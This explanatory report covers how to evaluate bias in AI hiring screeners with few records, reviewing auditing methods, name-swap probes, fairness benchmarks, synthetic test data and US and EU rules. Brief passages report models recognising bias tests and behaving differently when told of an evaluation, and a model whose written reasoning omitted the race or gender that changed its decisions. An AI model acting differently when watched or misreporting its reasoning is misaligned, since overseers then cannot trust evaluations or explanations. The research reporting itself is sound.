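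The set of possible language models is far too large to track this way. In *Audit Me If You Can*, Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) instead train two small models to imitate the answers the audited model has given so far. They train one to show the largest disparity that still fits those answers and the other to show the smallest. They then query the audited model with the texts on which the two disagree most.

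The first test of this method used a deliberately biased hate-speech detector. Estimating the detector's gap in AUC with an average error of 0.02 took 144 queries, compared with 5,956 for random sampling balanced across groups. In another test, GPT-4.1-mini identified people's occupations from short biographies. Estimating the gap between men and women with the same precision took 340 queries, compared with 1,748 for random sampling. The advantage was smaller for an error of 0.05, which took 148 queries compared with 212, and the method did worse than random sampling for roughly the first 100 queries.

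This wouldn't help the employer much. Both experiments used about 50,000 texts whose groups and correct answers were known, and the method only reduced how many of them the auditor had to submit. The employer can submit all its files, but it has only 200 and seldom knows which applicants were capable. The method is better suited to an outside auditor with plenty of labelled cases and limited access to the model.

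In *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) present a method that learns how a model's decisions compare between groups without reconstructing the whole model. It also identifies the kinds of cases in which the disparity is largest. They prove limits on how many queries this takes, answering a question that Yan and Zhang had left open, and extend the method to audits in which the model's owner sometimes falsifies answers to hide a disparity.

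When expert time to judge the answers is the scarce resource, an auditor may prefer to search for a group that the model serves badly. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) adapts the betting tests described earlier for this purpose. The false-alarm rate stays within its limit even if the auditor uses earlier results to choose which group to test next. Some of the paper's tests reached a conclusion after only 20 judged cases. But because the auditor deliberately looks for problems, the results can't show how large the average disparity is. If the auditor was unlikely to find a problem, a pass is also only weak evidence about how the model serves its other users.

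## Do probes and synthetic data predict what happens to real people?

The effect that a counterfactual probe measures can be smaller or larger than the disparity that real applicants experience.

Suppose the employer's screener ignores names but penalises gaps in work history. Half of the group B applicants have such a gap, compared with one in eight from group A.

| | Group A advanced | Group B advanced |
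|---|---|---|
| No career gap | 63 of 140 (45%) | 9 of 20 (45%) |
| Career gap | 1 of 20 (5%) | 1 of 20 (5%) |
| All applicants | 64 of 160 (40%) | 10 of 40 (25%) |

Swapping the names on all 200 files would change no decisions, so the probe would find no effect, even though group B's selection rate is 15 points lower. To find the cause, the evaluator would have to probe the career gap itself, by adding one to some files and removing it from others. If a feature has the same effect in both groups, its contribution to the disparity is:

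contribution = effect of the feature × difference in how common it is

Here, multiplying the 40-point effect by the difference (50% − 12.5%) gives the whole 15-point gap. Whether the penalty is fair depends partly on whether people with career gaps do the job less well, which a probe can't measure.

A probe can also detect an effect that hardly matters in practice. Suppose distinctive group B names lower the screener's selection rate by 5 percentage points. If only 8 of the 40 group B applicants have such names, and nobody in group A does, the same formula gives a contribution of 1 point, or about one lost interview every two and a half years. If the employer's software removes names before the screener reads the files, the contribution is zero.

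Removing names doesn't always remove signals of race or gender, though. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) added membership of a college alumni network to anonymised résumés. Several open models favoured candidates linked to Howard and Morehouse, both historically Black colleges, over those linked to Georgetown and Emory. The preference shrank when the researchers neutralised a pattern in the models' internal activity that they had linked to race in separate data. This suggests that race played a part, although the colleges may also differ in other ways, such as prestige. In Japanese-format résumés, by contrast, *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) concluded from a test with a privacy filter that the name carried most of the information about gender.

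### The objection to changing race or sex alone

Evaluators often describe a probe as changing a person's race or sex while keeping everything else equal. The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann and the philosopher Lily Hu argue that this idea is confused because race and sex are social categories. On their view, being a member of one partly means having a certain social position, which includes how other people treat you and what they read into your choices. An evaluator can in principle change sex and hold a career gap fixed if the gap is merely an effect of sex. But if childcare and the career gaps that follow from it are part of what it means to be a woman in a given society, an evaluator who holds them fixed changes only part of the category.

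The measured effect depends on what the evaluator changes. In the career-gap example, the effect is zero if the evaluator changes only the names, but 15 points if the evaluator also gives each file a work history typical of the new group. We can't tell from the data which comparison is right, because that depends on a moral or legal judgement about which differences between groups the employer should have to justify.

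Defenders of probes can reply that a probe changes a signal of race, such as a name, rather than race itself, and measures how the model responds. That response is real and repeatable whatever race turns out to be, and an employer would struggle to defend a screener that rejects a file only because of the name on it. But reporting the result as the effect of race would be a mistake. Lukk (2026) calls names relatively thin cues in *FairFund-Bench*, a test of how models distribute charitable aid. Other cues, such as dialect or an explicit statement of identity, can lead to contradictory conclusions about the same model.

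### Rating, ranking and deciding

Lukk designed the benchmark to test whether audits get different results because auditors pose the question in different ways. It contains 600 requests for help with medical bills, rent or education, under names that signal race and gender. Fourteen models rated single requests from 1 to 5, ranked requests in groups, and divided $10,000 among the requests in a group. In ratings, requests with Asian names scored 0.05 points higher than those with white names, and those with Black names scored 0.09 points higher. In rankings, requests with Asian names placed 0.067 positions lower than those with white names, or about one place in every 15 rankings, while Black names made no detectable difference. An auditor would therefore have reported either a small advantage or a small penalty for Asian claimants, depending on whether they used only ratings or only rankings.

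*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested whether the same reversal occurs in hiring, lending and emergency triage. It used 12 public profiles for each domain, each with 40 different names, to test five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The table shows the hiring results for Black names compared with white names. A negative number means that Black names did worse.

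| Format | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Rating from 1 to 5 | 0.047 points | 0.002 to 0.092 |
| Yes-or-no decision | −0.2 percentage points | −0.5 to 0.2 |
| Ranking of four applications | 0.008 positions | −0.044 to 0.060 |

The reversal did not appear. None of the 36 planned comparisons across three domains, three formats and four groups was significant after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction. The researchers added more data to the ranking result because their first estimate was too imprecise. With those data, they could rule out a ranking penalty for Black names in hiring as large as the one Lukk found for Asian names, but they could not rule out one that large in lending or triage.

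It is still unclear why the two studies differ. Vohra and Ravikiran let models give tied ranks, which might have hidden preferences that a forced order would have revealed. When they reran Lukk's requests on their own five models, both estimates had the same signs as the originals, but neither was clearly different from zero.

The order of the applications had a small effect. The candidate listed first ranked 0.11 positions higher on average, or 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest effect of race or gender was 0.049 standard deviations. Vohra and Ravikiran conclude that audit results reflect the design of the audit more than demographic bias. Their evidence is weak, because the difference between the two effects could be due to chance, and neither the format nor the wording of the request made a detectable difference. Evaluators should still rotate the order so that every group appears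 equally often in each place.

When the researchers first tested reworded instructions, they mistakenly assigned the Black names to weaker applications. Those applications had an average rating of 3.01, compared with 3.43 for the applications with white names, which looked like a large penalty caused by the new wording. But the same two sets of applications had averaged 2.96 and 3.39 under the original wording. After the researchers reassigned the names so that each application appeared equally often with each group, the averages became 3.23 for Black names and 3.17 for white names. An employer could make the same mistake by testing group A names on one batch of files and group B names on another. Running every file with names from both groups prevents it.

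Vohra and Ravikiran also tested their method by adding artificial disparities of known size to the triage rankings. They recovered 96% of the largest disparity and about three quarters of a disparity half that size, but could not distinguish the two smallest (a tenth and a fifth of the largest) from zero. The employer could run a similar check by changing a random tenth of the group B versions' advancements to rejections and repeating the analysis. If the analysis misses this added bias, finding no bias in the original data is weak evidence that there is none.

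### When a test is too obvious

Lukk also compared two ways of presenting requests side by side. When the requests were identical except for the names, most models divided the money equally, and the average gap between racial groups was $36. When the requests also told different stories, which made the test less obvious, the average gap was $121. Lukk concludes that obvious tests understate bias. But some of the increase may be noise, because varying the stories creates more chance differences, and these don't cancel out in an average that ignores which group received more.

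Equal treatment of otherwise identical requests is also weak evidence that a model has a concealed racial preference. The models Vohra and Ravikiran tested always gave equal ranks when applications differed only in the name, but they did the same when the only difference was a hobby or a neighbourhood. The models described 89% of the name-only prompts as fairness or bias tests, but it is unclear whether recognising a test changes the measured bias between groups. *Value Leakage* (2026) did find that telling models about an evaluation greatly reduced a different bias, toward the models' own values.

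In Lukk's benchmark, the cause of a person's hardship affected the amount they received more than their name did. Models gave an average of $469 more to people whose hardship had an outside cause, such as a layoff, than to people whose hardship resulted from their own choice, such as quitting. If one group's requests mentioned quitting more often, that group would receive less money even if the models ignored names, just as career gaps can produce a disparity in hiring.

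### Simple tests and realistic prompts

Many published bias tests do not resemble real deployments. *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) examined whether such tests can identify the model that is least biased in realistic use. One simple test measured whether a model was more likely to continue a phrase such as "accountant is" with a male or a female word. For the realistic tests, models wrote bedtime stories, profiles of imaginary software users and exercises for English learners about people in 40 occupations, and the researchers counted the pronouns.

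Among three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 model, the middle one was the least biased on all three simple measures. It was the least biased in only two of nine realistic comparisons, fewer than the three expected on average from picking a model at random. Results for four sizes of Google's Flan-PaLM were similar. Results also differed between the realistic tasks, so a model that wrote balanced bedtime stories did not necessarily write balanced exercises. Seven old models are too few to show that simple tests never work, but a vendor that cites a simple test as evidence about a hiring tool should have to show that the test predicts how the tool behaves in hiring.

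Karvonen and Marks found that realistic details can create a bias that doesn't appear in a simpler hiring test. They gave models real résumés with different names and told them not to discriminate. With a basic prompt, four open models had racial gaps in interview rates of about 2 points or less. When the researchers added a company's name, location and a description of its culture from Meta's careers page, Mistral Small's gap rose from 2 points to 11, in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6–9 points in the same direction.

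Other changes to the prompt had effects that would have been hard to predict. Asking the commercial models to explain their reasoning before deciding removed the gap, but telling them to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back. Deleting phrases about diversity from the company description made little difference. The explanations did not help find the bias. In 63 résumés where Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's race or gender, its written reasoning never mentioned either.

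Later studies support the direction of this bias more than its size. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* found that five models favoured women in a Japanese setting, even when the prompt told them to ignore names and gender. The newer models that Gao and colleagues tested favoured Black names where they showed a racial gap, but by no more than 3 points. This doesn't contradict Karvonen and Marks, because Gao and colleagues used the same prompt throughout and did not test whether company details change the result. Vohra and Ravikiran's finding of no significant bias doesn't contradict them either, because the prompts were very short.

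The layout of a prompt can affect a bias score. Tang, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores*, gave 13 models two standard bias tests in 22 layouts. The layouts differed only in how they labelled the answer options and whether the model answered before or after its explanation. Across the tests' four scores, layout accounted for 55–90% of the variation for a typical model and topic. These percentages make the effect look larger than it is, because the only other source of variation was randomness between repeated runs, and scores unrelated to layout would give about 19%. Some of the paper's examples of scores that changed sign also compare a clear bias with a score of almost exactly zero. But the models' rankings changed a lot between layouts, so a vendor could make its model look better by choosing a favourable layout.

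A prompt that draws attention to gender may make a model look more neutral than it would be in ordinary use. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (Gao and Kreiss, 2025) tested which pronouns six open models chose for people with physical features such as a moustache or long hair. When the prompt mentioned gender or read like a test instruction, the models were more likely to choose "they" and less likely to choose "he".

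### Generating test cases for small groups

A probe modifies existing cases. When an evaluator has too few cases to modify, another option is to generate synthetic test data. Van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues (2023), in *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*, developed a method called 3S for models that make predictions from tables of data:

1. Train a generator on the real test data, including the true outcomes. The generator consists of two neural networks, one that produces artificial records and one that tries to tell them apart from real ones.
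2. Use it to produce many records from the group of interest.
3. Run the model under evaluation on these records and compare its predictions with the generated outcomes.
4. Optionally, repeat this with several separately trained generators and use the spread of their results to measure uncertainty.

The generator has no extra information about the small group, so it can help only by applying patterns from the rest of the data, which is a form of pooling. Unlike a hierarchical model, it doesn't show how much each estimate depends on other groups.

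In an experiment with US census data, the researchers trained the generator on about 2,100 records and compared its estimates with results from 19,600 other real records. For combinations of two characteristics, the synthetic estimates of accuracy were off by 11.9 points on average, compared with 20.3 for estimates from the real test data alone. The researchers left out combinations with fewer than 100 real cases, so the comparison excludes groups as small as the employer's. With at least 100 cases, sampling error alone should make an accuracy estimate wrong by no more than about 4 points on average, so something else must account for most of the 20.3-point error. The comparison is therefore poor evidence that synthetic data solve the problem of small samples.

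A separate comparison of generators with fixed training settings shows how badly the method can fail for one group. The table gives the best generator's results for five racial groups in the census data.

| Group's share of records | Average error in estimated accuracy |
|---|---|
| 86% | 0.3 points |
| 9% | 17.6 points |
| 3% | 3.0 points |
| 1% | 1.1 points |
| 1% | 1.0 points |

The second group would have had about 190 people in the test data. A direct estimate from that many people should be off by at most about 3 points on average, so the synthetic estimate was roughly six times worse. The error also varied little between repetitions, so averaging more of them would not have removed it. Yet this generator had the best scores for overall realism. Those scores depend mainly on the largest groups, and an evaluator who relied on them would have missed the problem.

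With fewer people, a generator may invent a pattern. Suppose the employer trains one on its 200 files, only 12 of which are from group B women, and uses it to produce 10,000 applications from that group. If the generator relies mainly on the other applicants, it may produce files that resemble those of group A women with a different label, and leave out whatever leads the screener to reject real group B women. If it relies mainly on the 12, it may copy coincidences, such as three of them having worked for the same shop. In both cases, the selection rate among the 10,000 files would have a margin of error below 1 percentage point, but the files might not resemble any real applicants.

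Training several generators reveals only part of this uncertainty, because they all learn from the same 12 people. In a test on subgroups with fewer than ten members, the 3S intervals spanned 10–20 points. Van Breugel and colleagues consider that too wide to be useful and advise collecting more data. Yet the intervals are probably too narrow to reflect the full uncertainty, since an ordinary interval for an accuracy rate based on ten people typically spans about 40 or 50 points.

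3S looked more promising for predicting how a model will perform in a new population. In another experiment, the researchers trained the generator on US prostate cancer patients and adjusted its output to match a few basic facts about British patients. The resulting estimates of the models' accuracy in Britain were off by about 2 points on average, compared with 26 points when the researchers assumed the models would perform as they had in the US. A small clinic could supply similar facts about its own patients long before it had enough outcomes to test a model. However, matching only one fact was not enough. The researchers had also selected patients so that half had died in each country, so the experiment didn't test whether the method works when death rates differ.

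People can also write test cases by hand. Lukk did this to keep language models' biases out of the test, and used data from 1.3 million real fundraising campaigns to choose realistic lengths and topics. But the 600 requests came from 75 templates by a single author, so they may reflect that author's habits.

### Checking a probe against local use

Before changing any names, the employer can resubmit its 200 real files unchanged, with the live prompt, settings and threshold. The screener should advance about 64 applicants from group A and 10 from group B, mostly the same people as before. If it advances 20 from group B, the test differs from the deployment in some way, perhaps because the vendor has updated the model. A probe's results would then not apply to the decisions that real applicants received.

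The test should include every step between the application and the decision. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) studied systems in which a language model summarises each résumé before it is assessed. They examined nearly a million summaries from four models and found that changing the name had little effect on the facts but sometimes changed the evaluative language. In simulated hiring based on these summaries, the changes in language made decisions less stable in both directions. A comparison of average selection rates could miss this, so the employer should also count how many decisions reverse when the name is changed.

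The employer should then look for other features that differ between the groups in its files, such as career gaps, and probe the most common ones. If the features don't interact, their contributions should add up to the 15-point gap in those files. If names account for 1 point and career gaps for 9, the remaining 5 come from something the employer hasn't tested.

Employers need to compare predictions from synthetic data or a vendor's tests with their own real results, but a few cases can reveal only large errors. Suppose the screener advances 25% of synthetic group B women but advanced only 1 of 12 real ones. If the true rate were 25%, one or none of the 12 would advance in about 16% of years, so the real result is consistent with the prediction. That probability falls below 5% only if the synthetic rate is above about 34%.

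Outcomes after screening can also provide clues. Suppose interviewers approve 7 of the 10 group B applicants whom the screener advanced and 32 of the 64 from group A. That might mean the screener holds group B to a higher standard, but with only ten people, a difference of 20 points could easily be chance. The employer could make better use of its recruiters' time by having them reread the files for which the probe changed the decision, with the names hidden. Their judgements would help show which decision was right in each case. Because these files are not a random sample, they can't show how often the screener is wrong overall.

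## What do laws and official guidance say when numbers are small?

When records are scarce, a rule can excuse an organisation from an evaluation, let it use other data instead, or lengthen the evaluation period. Rules differ in which of these they allow and how they define "small".

| Rules | What happens when numbers are small | What counts as small |
|---|---|---|
| US federal guidelines, on gaps in selection rates | Agencies may consider a longer period or similar use elsewhere | Numbers "too small to be reliable" |
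| US federal guidelines, on fairness studies | Small employers can generally skip them | Too few workers in each group for a meaningful study |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | An auditor may use other employers' records or test data | Too few records for a "statistically significant" audit |
| Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024 | Small organisations can skip impact assessments | Fewer than 50 full-time employees |
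| EU AI Act | The developer must still check for bias | No threshold |

### The four-fifths rule

The oldest of these rules are in the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), part of the Code of Federal Regulations. Four federal agencies adopted the guidelines together, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the ban on job discrimination in Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The guidelines cover any procedure an employer uses to make employment decisions, so they also apply to AI screeners.

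Section 4D contains the four-fifths rule, the source of the 0.8 threshold for adverse impact. The employer's impact ratio of 0.625 is well below that threshold, but the ratio doesn't account for how many people it covers. The table compares the rule with the employer's z-test for a year with 160 and 40 applicants.

| | Chance of a flag if the screener advances 37% of both groups | Chance of a flag if it advances 40% and 25% |
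|---|---|---|
| Impact ratio below 0.8 | About 33% | About 80% |
| Significant at the 0.05 level | 5% | 41% |

The four-fifths rule alone would usually detect the 15-point gap, but it would also flag an even-handed screener in one year out of three.

Section 4D allows two exceptions to the four-fifths limit. A difference within the limit may still count as adverse impact if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", which matters mainly to large employers. A difference that breaks the limit might not count if it comes from small numbers and isn't statistically significant. At the hypothetical employer's volume, any gap large enough to be statistically significant also breaks the limit, so the second exception makes the rule equivalent to a significance test, with the same low power.

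When the figures indicate adverse impact but the numbers are too small to be reliable, the guidelines let the agencies consider results over a longer period, or results from elsewhere if others used the procedure "in the same manner in similar circumstances". Adding a second year at the same selection rates would reduce the employer's p-value from 0.08 to about 0.01. Requiring similar circumstances also guards against some of the errors that come from merging unlike deployments.

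However, this provision applies only when the small sample suggests adverse impact. If three more group B applicants had advanced, the impact ratio would have been 0.81, and section 4D would not have called for more evidence. But the 95% interval for the gap would have run from −9 to 24 points, so the reassuring result would have been as unreliable as the alarming one. Section 15 partly addresses this problem. An employer with too few selections to judge the impact of its hiring process should keep collecting records on each step until it has enough, or until the job changes substantially.

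Employers must keep records even when volumes are low. If an employer has none, and a group is underrepresented in the job compared with the relevant labour market, the agencies may infer adverse impact from the missing data.

Section 4C can make the numbers smaller still, because the agencies usually look first at the whole hiring process and examine individual steps only if the final result shows adverse impact. Suppose the employer hires 16 people from group A and 4 from group B, which is 10% of the applicants in each. The agencies would normally not examine the screener, even though it advanced group B much less often. But that decision would depend on just four hires from group B. With three, the ratio of hiring rates would have been 0.75. However, in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court held that a balanced final result is no defence against a claim about one step.

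### Which studies a small employer can skip

The guidelines also describe a more demanding test, a fairness study, which checks whether a group that scores lower on a selection procedure also performs worse on the job. If the group does not perform worse, the procedure may be unfairly denying its members opportunities. The study requires performance records for enough workers in each group to produce statistically significant findings, but the employer in the example may hire only four people a year from group B.

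Section 14B(8) therefore places the duty to conduct fairness studies mainly on large employers, groups of employers and test developers. Small employers "utilizing their own selection procedures" are generally exempt because such studies would be technically infeasible for them, but they must still record selection rates and compare them between groups. The exemption lasts only while a study is infeasible, and the procedure must already have met the guidelines' validity standards, which require evidence that it predicts or reflects job performance. An employer that can't produce this evidence should change the procedure to remove the adverse impact or find another lawful justification for using it.

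An employer that buys its screener can rely on a study by the vendor or another customer if the study clearly demonstrates validity and the jobs involve substantially the same work. If that study didn't examine fairness and the employer can't run its own fairness study, it may use the screener until research elsewhere shows unfairness or its own study becomes feasible. The agencies also encourage employers to run studies together. They do not accept a vendor's reputation, sales material or customer testimonials as evidence of validity.

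This division of labour is reasonable because a developer can reach sample sizes that its customers never will. It works only if someone makes developers do their part. Under the guidelines, employers should consider the available evidence of fairness when they choose a product, but they are still responsible for compliance.

### The guidelines' uncertain future

US agencies are now abandoning this framework. It rests on disparate-impact liability, under which an employer may have to justify a practice that disadvantages one group, even unintentionally. President Trump rejected much of this theory in an executive order in April 2025. That September, the EEOC told its field offices to close their disparate-impact investigations by the end of the month, according to the law firm Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). The firm also reports that the agency eliminated the roles of many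 of its statisticians and labour economists, the staff best placed to judge evidence from small samples.

On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel declared the guidelines unlawful and unconstitutional. Its opinion, *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), argues that unequal results should lead to liability only when they strongly suggest intentional discrimination. On this view, an employer need only show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose, while a plaintiff must prove that the specific practice caused the disparity and that an equally effective alternative would cause less disparity.

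The opinion's central objection is that disparate-impact liability pushes employers to make decisions by race. Its main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano*, in which the city of New Haven threw out the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates had done better. The Office of Legal Counsel notes in a footnote that the guidelines don't require validity studies where there is no adverse impact, but an employer often can't know whether there is any until it has studied the question. It concludes that the guidelines bring race into the assessment of nearly every employment practice.

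This objection has some force for small employers. A small employer that applied the four-fifths rule mechanically would see false alarms in a third of years, and might adjust its decisions to balance the numbers. But section 4D already lets the agencies disregard differences that could result from small numbers. An employer can also count results by group without making decisions by group, and it can't find out whether a screener discriminates, intentionally or otherwise, unless it counts them.

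Other agencies have acted on the opinion. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, removed references to the guidelines from its regulations but still requires selection procedures to be job-related. The removal took effect on July 31, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*, and changes little in practice for private employers.

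The EEOC's own plans matter more to them. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) explains that the agency intends to rescind the guidelines through two rules. The first would withdraw its interpretation of the law, and the agency aims to finalize it in November 2026 and have it take effect in January 2027. The second would end the recordkeeping requirements and must first go through public comment. In October, Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the EEOC had sent a proposed rescission to the White House for review. No final rule appears to have been published by early December.

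A final rule rescinding the EEOC's *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978) would leave the Labor Department's version in place. Section 4D has the same wording in both, and the EEOC states in its plan that its rescission would not affect how other agencies apply the guidelines. The Labor Department's version was still in force in June 2026, although part of its authority came from a now-revoked executive order.

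### What US law still requires

On July 1, former EEOC leaders, including former chairs Charlotte Burrows and Jenny Yang, published a reply to the Justice Department's opinion. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) summarises their case. They point out that since 1964 Title VII has prohibited practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities, regardless of motive. They also object that the opinion relies heavily on a concurrence in *Ricci* that no other justice joined, and offers no evidence that the established reading of the law drives employers to make decisions based on race.

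They are particularly worried about AI because they think the opinion would let employers use unvalidated screening tools. Burrows (2026) argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that automated screeners can reject qualified people for reasons even the employer can't explain. She calls traditional civil rights law one of the few existing ways to hold anyone accountable.

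Whoever has the better constitutional argument, the opinion doesn't change the statute or bind the courts. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and a claim still has three steps:

1. The person suing shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. The person suing can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less impact.

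Title VII applies to employers with at least 15 employees, but it has no four-fifths rule and no minimum number of applicants. If the EEOC rescinds its guidelines, small employers could still be liable but would no longer have the agency's instructions on how to treat small numbers. Those instructions protect employers when a gap could easily be chance and allow evidence from other years. National Law Review says courts may continue to apply the guidelines' principles, and advises employers to keep their records. Labour economists and lawyers quoted in Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* warn that the opinion isn't permission to stop monitoring results.

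States can also enforce their own laws. California's regulations on automated decisions in employment, which took effect in October 2025, let a court consider whether an employer tested for bias, how good and recent the tests were, and what the employer did about the results. The regulations don't require employers to test. For an employer with 200 applicants, a well-designed counterfactual probe could probably help its defence more than a single impact ratio.

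### New York City's substitutes for missing data

Under New York City's Local Law 144, employers may not use an automated tool that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The auditor calculates selection or scoring rates, along with impact ratios, by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The employer must publish a summary of the results, but the law doesn't require it to act on them.

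According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), audits normally use historical data, meaning records from real use of the tool. An employer can rely on an audit of several employers' combined records if it contributed its own or is using the tool for the first time. If there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor may use test data instead.

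The department has not defined that phrase and leaves the judgement to the auditor. Strictly speaking, statistical significance describes results rather than audits. If the phrase meant that the audit must find a significant difference, an even-handed screener would fail 95% of the time. A more sensible reading is that the audit should have enough power, but someone must then choose the size of disparity it should detect, and the number of applicants needed depends heavily on that choice. With 300 applicants, one auditor could reasonably use the real records and report a minimum detectable disparity, while another could reasonably set them aside.

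The department also sets no minimum standard for test data, including how realistic they must be. The published summary must explain why the auditor used test data and where they came from, but the auditor could still test the screener on invented résumés that look nothing like the employer's applicants.

Combining employers' records provides enough data but can hide an individual employer's result. Suppose the vendor's 1,000 customers advance 40% of group A and 36% of group B overall, for a ratio of 0.90. The hypothetical employer can add its 200 records to the other 199,800 and publish the 0.90, although its own ratio is 0.625. The employers don't have to be hiring for similar jobs. The guidance permits merging but doesn't require it, although Bommasani and colleagues suggest that it does, so an auditor could publish each employer's or position's results beside the total.

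The rule for small groups has a different flaw. An auditor may leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, however many people it contains. Among the employer's 200 applicants, that means groups of three or fewer. The 12 group B women are 6% of the total, so the auditor must publish their impact ratio, which is 0.20 compared with group A men but would have been 0.40 if one more of them had advanced. In the vendor's combined records, the auditor could leave out a group of 3,900 people, which is enough to estimate its selection rate to within about 1.5 points. A threshold based on the number of people would make more sense. The summary must at least give the number of applicants in each category, so readers can see that the ratio of 0.20 came from 12 people. Auditors may add confidence intervals but aren't required to.

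The department also bars auditors from inferring applicants' race or sex, for example with software that guesses from names. The ban keeps wrong guesses from creating or hiding a disparity, but it makes samples smaller when applicants don't answer demographic questions. If 60% of the employer's applicants in each group left their race blank, as at pymetrics, only 64 people from group A and 16 from group B would remain, and the margin of error on the gap would grow from 15 points to about 24. The summary has to state how many people are in the unknown category, but it can't show how they fared by group.

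Compliance with the law has been hard to establish. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had student investigators check the websites of 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. The others were not necessarily breaking the law, because employers decide for themselves whether their tool assists decisions enough for the law to apply, and outsiders usually can't check that judgment.

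The New York State Comptroller's office examined enforcement in an audit published in December 2025. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. The city relied mostly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. Complaints are a poor way to find a biased screener at a small employer, since rejected applicants can't compare their own result with anyone else's.

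### Headcount in Colorado, no threshold in Europe

Colorado's 2024 AI Act included an exemption based on the size of the organisation. The Act would require organisations that use AI for important decisions, such as hiring, to run a risk-management programme and complete impact assessments that cover discrimination. An organisation with fewer than 50 full-time employees could skip both if it used the system as the developer intended, did not train it on its own data, and passed on the developer's impact assessment to the people affected. It would still have to tell people about the system and take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Legislators postponed the Act before it took effect and have since worked on replacing it, so the exemption may not have survived.

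Headcount is a poor measure of deployment volume. A company with 40 employees might be exempt despite screening 10,000 applicants a year, which is plenty for a conventional test, while a hospital with 5,000 employees might have to assess a model it uses for 30 patients a year. The exemption may be justified because it reduces costs for organisations with few staff, but it has little to do with whether an evaluation would reveal anything.

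The EU AI Act has no such exemption from its bias duties. It classes most AI used to recruit or select workers as high-risk. The provider, usually the developer, must examine its data for biases that could lead to discrimination, and the data must be sufficiently representative of the people on whom customers will use the system. Small companies get simpler paperwork and lower maximum fines. The organisation that uses the system has lighter duties, such as monitoring how it works and, where it controls the input data, ensuring they are relevant and representative. These duties don't depend on how many cases the organisation handles, but the Act doesn't specify how many people from each group a test should include.

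These rules won't apply to hiring tools until December 2, 2027, because an amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed them. European employers already have to comply with older anti-discrimination directives, which prohibit neutral-looking practices that would put a racial or ethnic group at a particular disadvantage without good reason. The directive on race lets countries allow people to prove this "by any means", including statistics. If a small employer has too few records to prove anything, an applicant might therefore rely on a probe of the screener or on evidence of how it treats career gaps.

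## Does low volume justify skipping a bias evaluation?

An evaluation may be useful even when an organisation is legally exempt from it, and whether skipping it is justified depends largely on which part is skipped. Barocas and colleagues distinguish confirmatory evaluations, which test a stated hypothesis and aim for conclusive evidence, from exploratory ones, which don't. They regard most of the well-known evaluations of AI systems by group as exploratory. With 40 group B applicants a year, the employer can seldom confirm anything, so skipping the significance test may be sensible. Skipping everything else, including counting decisions, reading files and running probes, needs a stronger justification.

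### The case for skipping

An evaluation is worth running only if the result could change what the employer does. Suppose the employer thinks there is a 10% chance that its screener wrongly rejects an extra 15% of group B, and a 90% chance that it treats both groups alike. A non-significant result would lower the 10% only to about 6%, because the test misses such a gap more than half the time. An employer that would keep the screener at 10% would also keep it at 6%, so a non-significant result has almost no value for this decision.

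A significant gap against group B, however, would raise the probability to about 65%. If a fair screener would advance 37% of each group, the employer's actual result of 10 out of 40 raises the probability to about 36%, even though the result is not significant. Most of the useful information is therefore in the counts, which take almost no effort to collect. Low power with real applicants is also no reason to skip a counterfactual probe, which can use all 200 files.

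Low volume also limits the harm. If the flaw exists, six people from group B miss out on an interview each year because of it. With a 10% chance that it exists, the expected harm is 0.6 missed interviews a year, so an employer with little time might do more good by checking that its job adverts reach group B at all.

That estimate leaves out everyone the same model screens elsewhere, and it can lead to a lower standard for small groups. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* criticises a proposal by the computer scientist Michael Kearns and colleagues to multiply each group's disparity by its share of the data before comparing it with a tolerance. With a tolerance of 1 point, the selection rate for group B women, who are 6% of the employer's applicants, could be more than 16 points below the overall rate without a violation. A group that made up less than 1% would have no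 protection. The paper argues instead for "minimal justice", meaning that the standard should not be lower for some groups, such as those that have historically faced discrimination.

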